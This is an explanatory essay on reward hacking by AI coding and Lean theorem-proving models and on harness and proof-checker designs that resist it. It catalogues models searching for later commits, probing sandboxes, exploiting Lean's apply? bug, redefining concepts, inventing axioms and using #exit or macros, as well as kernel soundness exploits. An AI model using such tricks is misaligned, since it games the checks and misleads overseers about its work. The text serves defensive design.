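Another way to prevent answer lookup is to inspect each command before it runs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen Team that uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the team removed the project's links to GitHub and the branches and tags that could reveal later commits. As the model improved during training, it began trying to restore the GitHub link or download the project's history directly.

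The Qwen Team blocked any tool call that contained both a link to the project's repository and a keyword for network access, such as the name of a download program. They didn't cut off the network entirely because the agents also used it to install packages and read documentation. After a blocked call, the model received a message explaining what it had done wrong and could still solve the problem honestly.

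After adding the filter, the team read records of the model's attempts and concluded that the filter had "effectively eliminated" the cheating. The model kept learning, and its average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 during training. The team describes this as an emerging ability to handle long tasks. The number may also have risen because solving a bug takes more steps than downloading the fix, but the report doesn't give the number of turns without the filter, so the cause isn't clear.

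The filter is weaker than a network block because it looks for particular text in a command, like the word bans for GPU kernels, and would miss the same request written differently. It would also stop a model from reading the documentation in the project's own repository. The report gives no count of cheating before and after the filter was added, and a manual review could miss a way of cheating that nobody had thought to look for. A safer design would enforce network restrictions outside the sandbox and use the text filter mainly to explain to the model why a request failed.

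### What models try in a sealed environment

*Coding or Cheating?* combined most of these protections and examined what the models did. Each model worked in a disposable container with no administrator rights, no network access and only a minimal set of Python packages. The project's history contained no later commits. The models could read the project and run commands but couldn't change any files. Nine models attempted 20 difficult tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, three times each.

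The study counts an action as reward hacking when the agent seeks information from after the starting commit, or information that contains the answer. It has three levels of severity:

- **Low:** looking for later commits through ordinary Git commands, or trying to download the fix.
- **High:** searching Git's internal storage for commits that no branch or tag leads to.
- **Critical:** searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or testing the limits of the sandbox.

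Routine browsing of the history doesn't count, and neither does remembering the fix from training.

The table shows how many of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks had at least one such attempt in each model's three runs. It leaves out package searches on a task about a faulty build system, which the study considers ordinary engineering.

| Model | Any attempt | Low | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
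| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models also made attempts at all three levels on the Linux tasks, though Opus 4.8 made none. Some of these counts may be too high. For instance, listing a machine's installed libraries counts as critical, although a programmer might do that for an honest reason.

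The study takes Opus 4.8's clean record as a sign that earlier reports of cheating by Claude models don't apply to recent ones. The Cursor audit makes that doubtful, because the same model looked up the fix on the web in more than half of its attempts. In that test, the network was open and the model ran at its maximum effort setting. Jain also notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

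More models tended to try cheating on harder tasks. The only two tasks on which no model tried to cheat were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. Zhong and colleagues instead found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The results may differ because the models cheated in different ways. To fool a test, a model has to understand the code well enough to know what the test checks. It can search for a finished answer without understanding the code, and is more likely to do so when it gets stuck.

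In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash had to repair a video decoder. It recalled that a fix existed, tried to download it, looked for later commits, and then worked out a repair by studying the code. If a run like this passed the tests during training, GRPO would reinforce the whole attempt, including the failed searches. Even if a sealed harness keeps a model from finding the answer, training can therefore still strengthen its tendency to look for one. To weaken that tendency, the designer would have to penalise the searches or leave those steps out of the update.

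## Setting up a proof assistant to accept only real proofs

Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs, so even a well-sealed harness can accept a wrong program. A proof assistant can check the whole answer, because a small program inside it, the proof kernel, confirms that every step of the proof is valid. In the cases described here, models earned reward without fooling the kernel, through proofs it had never accepted, proofs of easier theorems, or proofs that rested on invented axioms.

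### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and it treats a mathematical statement as a type. In most programming languages, a type such as "whole number" describes the values an expression can have, and the compiler rejects an expression of the wrong type. In Lean, the values of the type "P and Q" are its proofs, and each one is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. Proving a theorem means writing an expression of the right type. This theorem says that if "P and Q" is true, so is "Q and P":

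```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line is the statement, in which `h` stands for a proof of "P and Q". The other lines are tactics, commands that build a proof. `constructor` splits the goal into Q and P, and each `exact` supplies one half of `h`. Lean's front end runs the tactics and assembles the proof, which here is the two halves of `h` in reverse order. The proof kernel then checks that this pair has the type "Q and P". If it does, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of everything declared so far, and saves it in a compiled file.

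Some tactics run long searches and have bugs, but a buggy tactic normally can't create a false theorem, because the proof kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a mathematician groups them together.
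- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to have one.

The placeholder `sorry` uses another axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The proof kernel accepts proofs that use this axiom, though the front end is supposed to print a warning. The command `#print axioms swap` lists every axiom that the theorem `swap` depends on, including those used by its helper lemmas.

Lean's native evaluation also gives a model more room to cheat. A tactic such as `native_decide` settles a statement by running compiled code, and the proof kernel accepts the result without checking it. This is fast, but an error in the compiler, or in code that replaces a function's normal definition, can produce a false theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference, the axiom listing for a proof that uses native evaluation includes `Lean.trustCompiler`.

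The other feature is metaprogramming, which lets a Lean file define new notation, tactics and commands, and run any code while Lean compiles it. A proof file can therefore change how Lean reads the theorem that follows, or alter other files on the machine if no sandbox prevents it.

### A missing theorem that passed the check

In late April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two theorem-proving models, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes training with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. The larger model solved 49 problems from PutnamBench, a set of about 650 problems from a North American university competition. The smaller model solved 13 that the larger one had not. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary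 number. The paper discusses this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and includes two examples.

Jiang (2025) started a thread about the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* models on the Lean community's chat forum. The next day, a participant noticed that both examples used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` searches the library for theorems that might apply and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can keep working.

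Lean should then have printed a warning, but DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which had a bug. Over the next few days, participants worked out what happened:

1. `apply?` inserted a special form of `sorry` that Lean normally uses after it has already reported an error. Here it had reported nothing, but it still suppressed later messages about the theorem.
2. `Cardinal.toNat` left a technical parameter of the proof undetermined, which is an error.
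3. Because of that error, Lean never added the theorem to its environment. It printed no error, and the build finished successfully.

Thomas Zhu, one of the participants, found that the same combination let a one-line "proof" of a contradiction compile without an error. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said that its verifier relied on Lean's messages and that the new one should work the same way. Such a verifier would give Zhu's proof full reward even though the theorem doesn't exist.

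Listing the axioms would have exposed the problem. Lean 4.9.0's other messages were misleading, but its axiom listing prints "unknown constant" because there is no theorem with that name. The thread was confusing on this point because some participants first tried the proof in Lean 4.19, where a separate bug made the listing report no axioms, although Lean did print an error. A harness that required both a build without errors and a printed list of permitted axioms would have rejected the proof on either version. Searching the listing for `sorryAx` would not have been enough, since "unknown constant" doesn't contain that word.

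Upgrading Lean would also have removed the `apply?` bug, which affected versions up to 4.12.0, but an upgrade can break valid proofs. When another participant ran DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, on Lean 4.19, 73 of them failed, mostly because the library had renamed theorems. A designer who upgrades during training can expect similar false rejections until the model learns the new names.

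Three published proofs relied on the bug: the two printed examples and one of the 439 miniF2F solutions. The other miniF2F solutions and all 49 of the larger model's PutnamBench proofs passed an independent checker called SafeVerify. But George Tsoukalas, who ran the PutnamBench leaderboard, found that faulty formal statements had made two of the 49 problems too easy. With those statements corrected, the score was 47.

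DeepSeek later revised the paper to acknowledge that the smaller model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, and stated that the larger model's outputs didn't show this behaviour. However, the faulty miniF2F solution also disappeared from the published files, and the larger model's score in that category fell from 18 out of 18 to 17. A participant in Jiang's thread pointed out that this suggests the larger model had used the bug at least once.

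Two stages of the training could have reinforced the trick. In the first, DeepSeek repeatedly collected proofs of problems that earlier versions of the model had failed to solve, and fine-tuned the model on every proof that Lean verified. Honest attempts are most likely to fail on these problems, so the training data would contain few honest proofs of them alongside a fake one. In the second stage, GRPO compared 32 attempts at each theorem. If a fake proof was the only one to pass, its advantage would have been about 5.6 under the standard formula.

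Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, was surprised that the models hadn't used `apply?` everywhere, since it appeared to prove anything. A likely reason is that `apply?` usually produced a warning in Lean 4.9.0. The trick worked only when the proof also contained something like `Cardinal.toNat`, so a model had to find the combination by chance.

The participants also argued about what to call the bug. Rute at first described it as a soundness bug, but Patrick Massot, a mathematician, objected that the term means specifically that the proof kernel has accepted a false theorem. Here the proof kernel had accepted nothing. Massot mainly blamed an AI pipeline that never checked whether the proof kernel had accepted the proof. Rute gave up the term but maintained that the bug was serious, because hardly any Lean users run an external check. Massot's distinction is useful for designing a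 reward because it shows that DeepSeek could have prevented the exploit without changing the proof kernel, by basing the reward on whether the proof kernel accepted the proof instead of on the front end's messages.

### Nine cheats in one training run

In March 2026, Meituan's LongCat team reported a much more widespread case in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. The team was training a 560-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean. The verifier checked that the file compiled with no errors or unproved statements, and that the target theorem still had its original definition. The model could edit everything else in the file, because honest proofs often need helper lemmas and extra definitions. When the pass rate suddenly surged around step 80 of training, the team investigated and found nine kinds of cheating, which fall into three of the exploit classes introduced earlier.

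| Exploit class | What the model's file did |
|---|---|
| Statement substitution | Proved a trivial theorem under the original name |
| Statement substitution | Added a contradictory premise as a global variable |
| Statement substitution | Redefined a concept that the theorem uses |
| Statement substitution | Changed a definition supplied with the problem |
| Statement substitution | Gave a standard operation or relation a false local meaning |
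| Unproved assumption | Declared a convenient axiom |
| Unproved assumption | Marked definitions `unsafe`, so that a proof could rely on its own conclusion |
| Grader tampering | Used `#exit` to make Lean stop reading before it reached the theorem |
| Grader tampering | Used macros or other metaprogramming to bypass checks or hide errors |

The team illustrated the cheats on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. A non-empty set of positive whole numbers contains, for every n in the set, all positive divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to prove that the set contains every positive whole number. Suppose the problem file stores 2025 under the name `year`. A model can change `year` to 15, so that the difference is always zero. Every positive number divides zero, so the theorem becomes trivial. A model can also leave the numbers alone and declare that every number divides every other. Both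 cheats leave the text of the theorem unchanged.

To fix the verifier, the team wrote a parser that turns Lean code into a tree and compares the model's file with the original problem to find parts that could be used to cheat. They then resumed training from step 80. The table shows how many of 1,024 training problems each version of the model passed as the checks became stricter.

| Checks applied | Old verifier, step 100 | Repaired verifier, step 96 |
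|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the proof | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The file also passes the structural check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The check on the target theorem caught only 4 of the hacking model's proofs, while the structural check caught another 713. The model trained with the repaired verifier produced far more proofs that passed every check than the hacking model did, even though its pass rate under the old checks was much lower.

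The structural check still removed 203 of the repaired model's 702 remaining proofs, or 29%. The LongCat team describes the repaired model as better at avoiding fake proofs, but doesn't say how many of the 203 were cheats and how many were false rejections. Some were probably cheats, because training resumed from a point after the surge had begun, and the model had only 16 steps to unlearn the habit. Others may have been valid proofs containing something the parser treats as suspicious, such as harmless new notation.

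A designer could sort the rejected files into valid and invalid proofs by running each one through a checker that examines the finished proof. A proof is valid if its theorem has the right meaning, depends only on permitted axioms and passes the proof kernel, regardless of any notation the file defines.

### Five levels of checking

The simplest check rejects a file if Lean reports an error or if the text contains a banned word, such as `sorry`, `axiom` or `#exit`. This stops the most obvious cheats, but Lean has other words that do the same thing as `sorry`. In the thread *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) mentions AI developers who were surprised to discover these synonyms, presumably after a model had started using them. `apply?` can also insert a `sorry` without the word appearing in the file, and a macro can generate a banned command that the file never spells out. A word search also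 rejects a valid proof if its comments contain "sorry".

Listing the axioms catches a `sorry` in any helper lemma, as well as invented axioms and native evaluation. It doesn't show whether the theorem means what it appears to mean. Rute gives a two-line example in which the first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles, the axiom listing shows nothing wrong, and Lean displays the statement as `1 + 0 = 0`. A file can also change what the listing command does.

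The third level, lean4checker, reads the compiled file and runs everything in it through the proof kernel again. This catches theorems that got into the environment without a proper check. For example, Lean has a debugging option that turns off the kernel. Rute worries that if a model is told its proof passed the tactics but failed in the kernel, it might learn to use that option. Lean4checker would reject the resulting false proof.

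But lean4checker doesn't check whether a file proves the theorem the model was given. Several people said DeepSeek should have used it, and Rute replied that it would not have helped, because the theorem was missing and there was nothing to reject. Even an empty file would pass. The proof that redefines addition also passes, since 1 × 0 is 0.

*SafeVerify* adds a target file in which the designer states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. It runs the contents of both compiled files through the proof kernel, then checks that the model's file contains a theorem with the same name and type. It also allows only the three standard axioms and rejects definitions marked `unsafe` or `partial`. When a participant in Jiang's thread ran it on DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions, it reported that the faulty theorem was "not found in submission".

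In another test from the same thread, a file redefined the square root to return its input unchanged, and then "proved" that 2 = √2. SafeVerify rejected the file because the compiled statement no longer matched the target.

SafeVerify has gaps too. It doesn't check imported files, so a model that can write and import a second file can put anything in it. It also can't easily detect `implemented_by` and `extern`, two keywords that make a compiled function run different code from what its proofs describe. These keywords matter when the model has to write a working program along with its proof, and SafeVerify's documentation suggests banning them from the file's text. Finally, someone has to compile the model's file before SafeVerify can read it, and compiling it can run the model's code.

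The fifth level, comparator, compiles the model's file in a sandbox and sends the result to the checker in a plain exported format. The table shows how each tool, used alone, would handle six cheats, judging from the documentation and forum discussions.

| Cheat | Axiom listing | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` or an invented axiom in a helper lemma | Catches | Misses | Catches | Catches |
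| Theorem missing from the compiled file | Catches if an error counts as failure | Misses | Catches | Should catch |
| Redefined addition | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| False proof with the proof kernel turned off | Misses | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Unchecked theorem in an imported file written by the model | Misses | Catches if told to recheck imports | Misses | Catches |
| Code that alters the checker while the file compiles | Misses | Misses | Misses | Blocks if the sandbox holds |

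Checking the finished proof is more reliable than searching the text because finished proofs are written in a much smaller language. Lean source code has notation, macros and tactics, and a file can always add more, so a list of suspicious constructs is never complete. None of these exist in a finished proof. The LongCat team had to identify nine patterns in the text, but on the finished proof four questions cover them all:

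- Is the theorem there?
- Do its statement and every definition behind it match the original?
- Which axioms does it use?
- Does the proof kernel accept it?

This works much like the closed language proposed for GPU programs. The model can write its proof in an open language, but it earns reward only if the translation into a closed one is valid.

### Setting up comparator

Suppose a model has to prove the theorem `swap`. The designer writes a file called `Task.lean` that contains the statement with `sorry` as its proof. The model's answer goes in `Attempt.lean`. Comparator then needs a short configuration file:

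```
{
  "challenge_module": "Task",
  "solution_module": "Attempt",
  "theorem_names": ["swap"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The first two entries name the files, and the third names the theorem that must match. The fourth lists the three axioms that a proof may use. `swap` needs none of them, but much of Lean's mathematical library depends on all three, so a shorter list would reject many honest proofs. Proofs that use `sorry` or native evaluation fail because the axioms they need aren't listed. The ban on native evaluation would affect honest models too. For example, one of the LongCat team's sample proof sketches uses `native_decide` to work out that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The last entry turns on nanoda, a second proof kernel, to protect against errors in Lean's own.

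According to its documentation, *Comparator* then works through these steps:

1. It compiles the task file in a sandbox and exports the result.
2. It does the same with the model's file.
3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both, including definitions that those definitions use.
4. It checks the axioms behind the model's proof against the list.
5. It runs the exported proof through the proof kernel.

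Exporting the proof as text protects the checker from malicious compiled files. Lean's compiled files contain memory addresses that a program loading them uses without checking them, so a deliberately corrupted file could take over that program. With comparator, a separate sandboxed process reads the compiled file and passes only the exported text to the checker.

The third step blocks the redefined `year`, the false divisibility rule and the redefined addition, because each changes a definition behind the statement. Henrik Böving, comparator's developer, says in *FRO's new verifier*, a thread started by Rute (2025), that the comparison requires expressions to be identical, not merely equivalent. Another participant points out that if two files import different parts of the library, Lean can build the same statement in slightly different ways. A real proof could then be rejected, but the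 harness can avoid this by giving the task and the attempt the same imports.

Comparator's guarantee assumes that nobody has already compiled an untrusted file, including the model's, in the same project. Training could easily break this assumption by accident, because the sandbox lets a file write to the directory that holds the project's compiled files. One attempt could then leave an altered library for the next. A harness that checks thousands of attempts should start each one from a clean copy of the project, as with the separate grading sandboxes used for software projects.

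The documentation is less clear about whether comparator would have caught the `apply?` proof. The documented guarantee is that "all theorems in Solution" named in the configuration will match the task, use only permitted axioms and pass the proof kernel. Read literally, this doesn't cover a named theorem that is missing from the solution, and the listed steps don't include a check for one. When Rute asked whether the tool could withstand exploits of this kind, Böving answered that it works from the compiled file, so it doesn't accept a theorem that isn't there.

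Böving's answer is probably right, because comparator can't compare a statement or check a proof that doesn't exist. A designer can confirm this in a minute by submitting an empty file and checking that comparator rejects it. This particular bug doesn't depend on that answer in Lean versions after 4.12.0, because a failed `apply?` leaves an ordinary `sorry` in the theorem, which the axiom check rejects.

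Some tasks ask the model to supply an answer as well as a proof, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. Comparator allows this if the designer leaves a definition blank and lists its name in the configuration. The model can then define the answer as the conjecture itself and trivially prove that the two are equivalent. Comparator's documentation therefore says that a person or another program must always review such answers. For training, it is simpler to put the correct answer in the task file and ask only for the proof. The designer must still state the problem correctly, because comparator will accept a valid proof of a wrong formal statement.

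### When a faster check is enough

Comparator is slow because it rechecks the whole mathematical library every time. In October 2025, Böving reported that one proof took 20 seconds on a single processor core, and guessed that training needs checks of about a second or less. DeepSeek generated 8,192 proofs at each training step, 32 for each of 256 problems. At 20 seconds each, checking them all would take about 45 hours on one core, or just under three minutes on 1,000 cores. The total would be lower because only proofs that compile need the full check, but expensive GPUs may still sit idle until the checks finish.

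*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof-checking service built by the company Axiom Math. Its checker compares the model's theorem with a separate statement file and rejects mismatches, `sorry`, axioms outside the standard three and anything marked `unsafe`. On 1,000 requests from real use, its median time was under a second, about 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than comparator. AXLE keeps the library loaded between requests and runs each request in its own process, without network access or permission to write files.

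AXLE saves further time by assuming that the proof kernel has checked everything in Lean's environment. A file that uses metaprogramming to insert an unchecked theorem could therefore get a false proof accepted. Xin and colleagues say this is rarely an issue with AI-generated proofs, and they recommend the service for reinforcement learning.

This level of checking is enough for someone checking whether their own proof is finished, or for a model that isn't being trained on the verdict. Training is riskier, because a cheat that is rare at first can become common once it earns reward. DeepSeek's smaller model found a cheat that combined two obscure ingredients and that Lean's own users hadn't noticed.

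Giving the model less to write can make a fast check safer. In Jiang's thread, Leni Aniva describes how Pantograph, a tool for running Lean from other programs, can keep control of the theorem while the model submits one tactic at a time. The model never writes a whole file, so it has no place to declare an axiom or redefine addition. Pantograph also rejects any step that introduces a `sorry`. This resembles FunSearch, where the model filled in one function of a fixed program. But a long proof may need new definitions and lemmas, and the harness would need a controlled way to let the model add them.

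Böving suggested saving time another way, by treating every theorem in a trusted library as a permitted axiom. The checker then doesn't have to recheck the library's proofs, though it still has to compare the definitions. This is reasonable as long as the model can't alter the library.

A designer can also run a fast check on every attempt and use comparator, which is slower, to recheck a random sample of the proofs that pass. At 20 seconds each, 100 proofs take about 33 minutes on one core, or roughly two minutes on 16 cores. Rute points out that if a stricter checker rejects a proof that a weaker one accepted, there is either a bug or an exploit. The designer can then repair the fast check and restart training from an earlier saved version of the model, preferably one from before the cheat began to spread.

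## When the proof checker itself has a bug

Comparator and the other checkers described above leave the final decision to a proof kernel. If the kernel has a bug, a model can obey every rule of the harness and still earn reward for a false theorem. In 2026, people working with AI models found several such bugs in Lean's kernel.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The file contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's proof kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the second proof kernel that comparator can run.

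Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Any theorem follows from `False`, so a proof kernel that accepts this proof can be made to accept anything. This is the worst kind of checker bug for a training run because a model can reuse the same proof of `False` on every problem in the training set, whereas it would have to work out a new hard-coded answer for each one.

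The error was in how the proof kernel handled new types. A Lean file can define, for example, a tree whose branches are stored in a list of trees. The proof kernel translates such a nested definition into a simpler one and checks that. For some definitions, the translation dropped one part, so the proof kernel never checked it. Lean's front end normally checks that part first, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the proof kernel.

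Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, did check that ingredient, but it had an unrelated bug. It didn't verify a type name recorded in expressions that extract one part of a larger value. Kumar's proof had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that Lean's kernel ignored. That nanoda bug was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

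According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the bug works even through comparator. Exporting a proof as text blocks tricks that depend on corrupted memory, but this proof was ordinary readable text containing an invalid definition.

Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a new version the same day. They also added the exploit to a public test suite, made nanoda the default on comparator's website and began tracking nanoda's updates daily.

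Nobody has shown that the model behind the Collatz file chose to cheat. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked, only publicity stunts made to look that way. He works on Lean's checkers, so he would probably hear of a case. One party to a wager in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is betting that it will happen, because companies have strong reasons to train on theorem proving and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. DeepSeek's smaller prover had already learned to use the `apply?` bug, although that bug was in Lean's front end and the model probably came across it by chance during training.

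### Other errors, in other places

Before Kumar's file, another invalid proof got past Lean's checkers in 2026. In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted. The proof used metaprogramming to put a malformed number in the compiled file, which made the proof kernel's fast arithmetic go wrong. The axiom listing showed only `propext`, one of the three standard axioms. Comparator rejected the proof because the export step wrote the malformed number as an ordinary one, for which the proof doesn't work.

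SafeVerify was supposed to reject `unsafe` definitions, but it looked for them only after a step that had already skipped them. Its maintainer pushed a fix within six hours. Henrik Böving, comparator's developer, didn't think fixes like this could solve the wider problem. He argued that everyday Lean assumes a well-meaning user and cuts corners for speed, so the only consistent defence is never to load a compiled file from someone you don't trust.

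Patrick Hulin found another proof kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it three days before Kumar published his file. The exploit has to run in the same process as the proof kernel, so it doesn't affect comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in the proof kernel, and De Moura lists six fixes that resulted. All the bugs required metaprogramming, and nanoda caught every one.

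The Lean Kernel Arena, the public test suite that now contains the Collatz exploit, runs many proof checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a later proof of `False` that Lean 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 all accepted. The proof also involves a new type, for which the proof kernel generated a faulty rule. Exporting the proof didn't expose the error, because the kernel generated the same faulty rule when it read the exported text. Nanoda and lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, reject the proof, but two lesser-known checkers accept it.

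In September, the security company Trail of Bits found an error outside the proof kernel, again using GPT-5.6. Its *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition on extreme inputs. A proof could derive a contradiction by getting one result from native evaluation and the other from ordinary evaluation. The kernel was working as designed. A harness that permits only the three standard axioms rejects this proof, as it does any proof that uses native evaluation.

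### Leaving metaprogramming out of the language

The table compares how three protections, each used alone, would have handled these errors. The comparator column assumes that the comparator runs only Lean's own proof kernel and permits only the standard axioms.

| Error | Output language without metaprogramming | comparator | Up-to-date nanoda on the exported proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed number, January | Blocks | Catches | Should catch |
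| Hulin's bug, July | Blocks | Catches | Should catch |
| Collatz bug, July | Blocks | Misses | Catches |
| Bugs found with OpenAI, July | Blocks | May miss some | Catches |
| Faulty rule for a new type, August | Unclear | Misses | Catches |
| Compiled text function, September | Probably doesn't block | Catches through the axiom list | Catches if it also checks the axioms |

An output language without metaprogramming would have stopped the Collatz exploit before it reached the proof kernel. When people suggested removing metaprogramming from Lean for this reason, de Moura called the idea misguided. Lean's design treats the front end as untrusted, so the proof kernel has to reject a bad definition whatever the front end does. An attacker could also bypass the front end by writing a compiled file directly or modifying memory.

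His argument is right for Lean as a whole, where anyone can submit a file in any form. In a training harness, however, the designer decides what the model can submit. If the model can submit only source text, and the language has no way to run code while Lean compiles it, the model can't write a compiled file or modify memory. The proof kernel still has to be correct, but this restriction protects the training run during the weeks or months before someone finds the next bug.

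A list of permitted commands and tactics is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because new notation can hide a forbidden command. The harness should also apply the list before Lean processes the file. However, it would reject legitimate proofs that define their own tactics or notation.

For many training problems, a designer could go further and forbid the model from defining new types. Both the Collatz bug and the August bug depended on defining a new type, and a competition problem about divisibility can usually be solved with the types already in the library. A model building a new mathematical theory would need new types, so this restriction suits a training set of self-contained problems better than long research projects.

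### How much a second checker helps

Shortly after the Collatz episode, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned whether independent checkers were worth the trouble (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He wrote that he didn't know of any case where an independent checker had caught an error that the original proof kernel missed. Lean stores a complete record of each proof so that other programs can check it, and Paulson compared this to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down.

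Later evidence counts against his view. Nanoda caught all the bugs that Selsam's search found, and it rejects the August proof that three versions of Lean's proof kernel accepted. But these were deliberate tests, not false theorems that someone had believed until nanoda rejected them.

A second checker helps in training mainly because a model has to get past both at once. Suppose 1 in every 10,000 of a model's attempts contains a trick that gets past one checker, and an unrelated trick that gets past the other appears equally often. With DeepSeek's 8,192 proofs per step, a single checker would reward a false proof about once every step or two. If the tricks occur independently, both appear in the same proof once in 100 million attempts, or about once every 12,000 steps.

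This works only if fooling one checker earns no reward. If the harness gave partial credit, or told the model which checker had rejected its proof, the model could learn the tricks one at a time. The Collatz proof shows that one file can contain both tricks. A model may also have already learned about a checker's bugs from its original training data. This makes it particularly risky to run an old version of a checker, because its bugs are public.

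Shared code weakens the protection further. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official proof kernel because its handling of new types was copied from that kernel. Mario Carneiro is proving lean4lean correct. De Moura expects that the proof would have exposed the bug, but it hadn't reached that part of the code. Checkers written in Lean also share its compiler and its runtime, the code that manages memory while a program runs. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) describes a memory error found in that runtime in April, which could in principle affect all of these checkers.

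Lean's developers responded with checkers that are themselves formally verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is contradictory. This rules out mistakes like the one behind the Collatz bug. The assurance is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

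Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two checkers share the same logic, which the consistency proof covers. Running both protects against an error in one compiler, because the other is unlikely to have the same error.

Since Lean 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project and rechecks it with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official proof kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, which is fast enough to recheck a sample of the proofs that earned reward.

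### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read through for tricks. Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. The post noted that nobody had systematically asked them about the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code.

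For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers answered all four within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results:

- **Is the statement correct?** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Comparator and con-leche's own comparison tool both matched the theorem to a separate file that imported only Mathlib.
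- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official proof kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers in other programming languages accepted the exported proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents many of the individual runs. The exported proof took up about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out an altered library.

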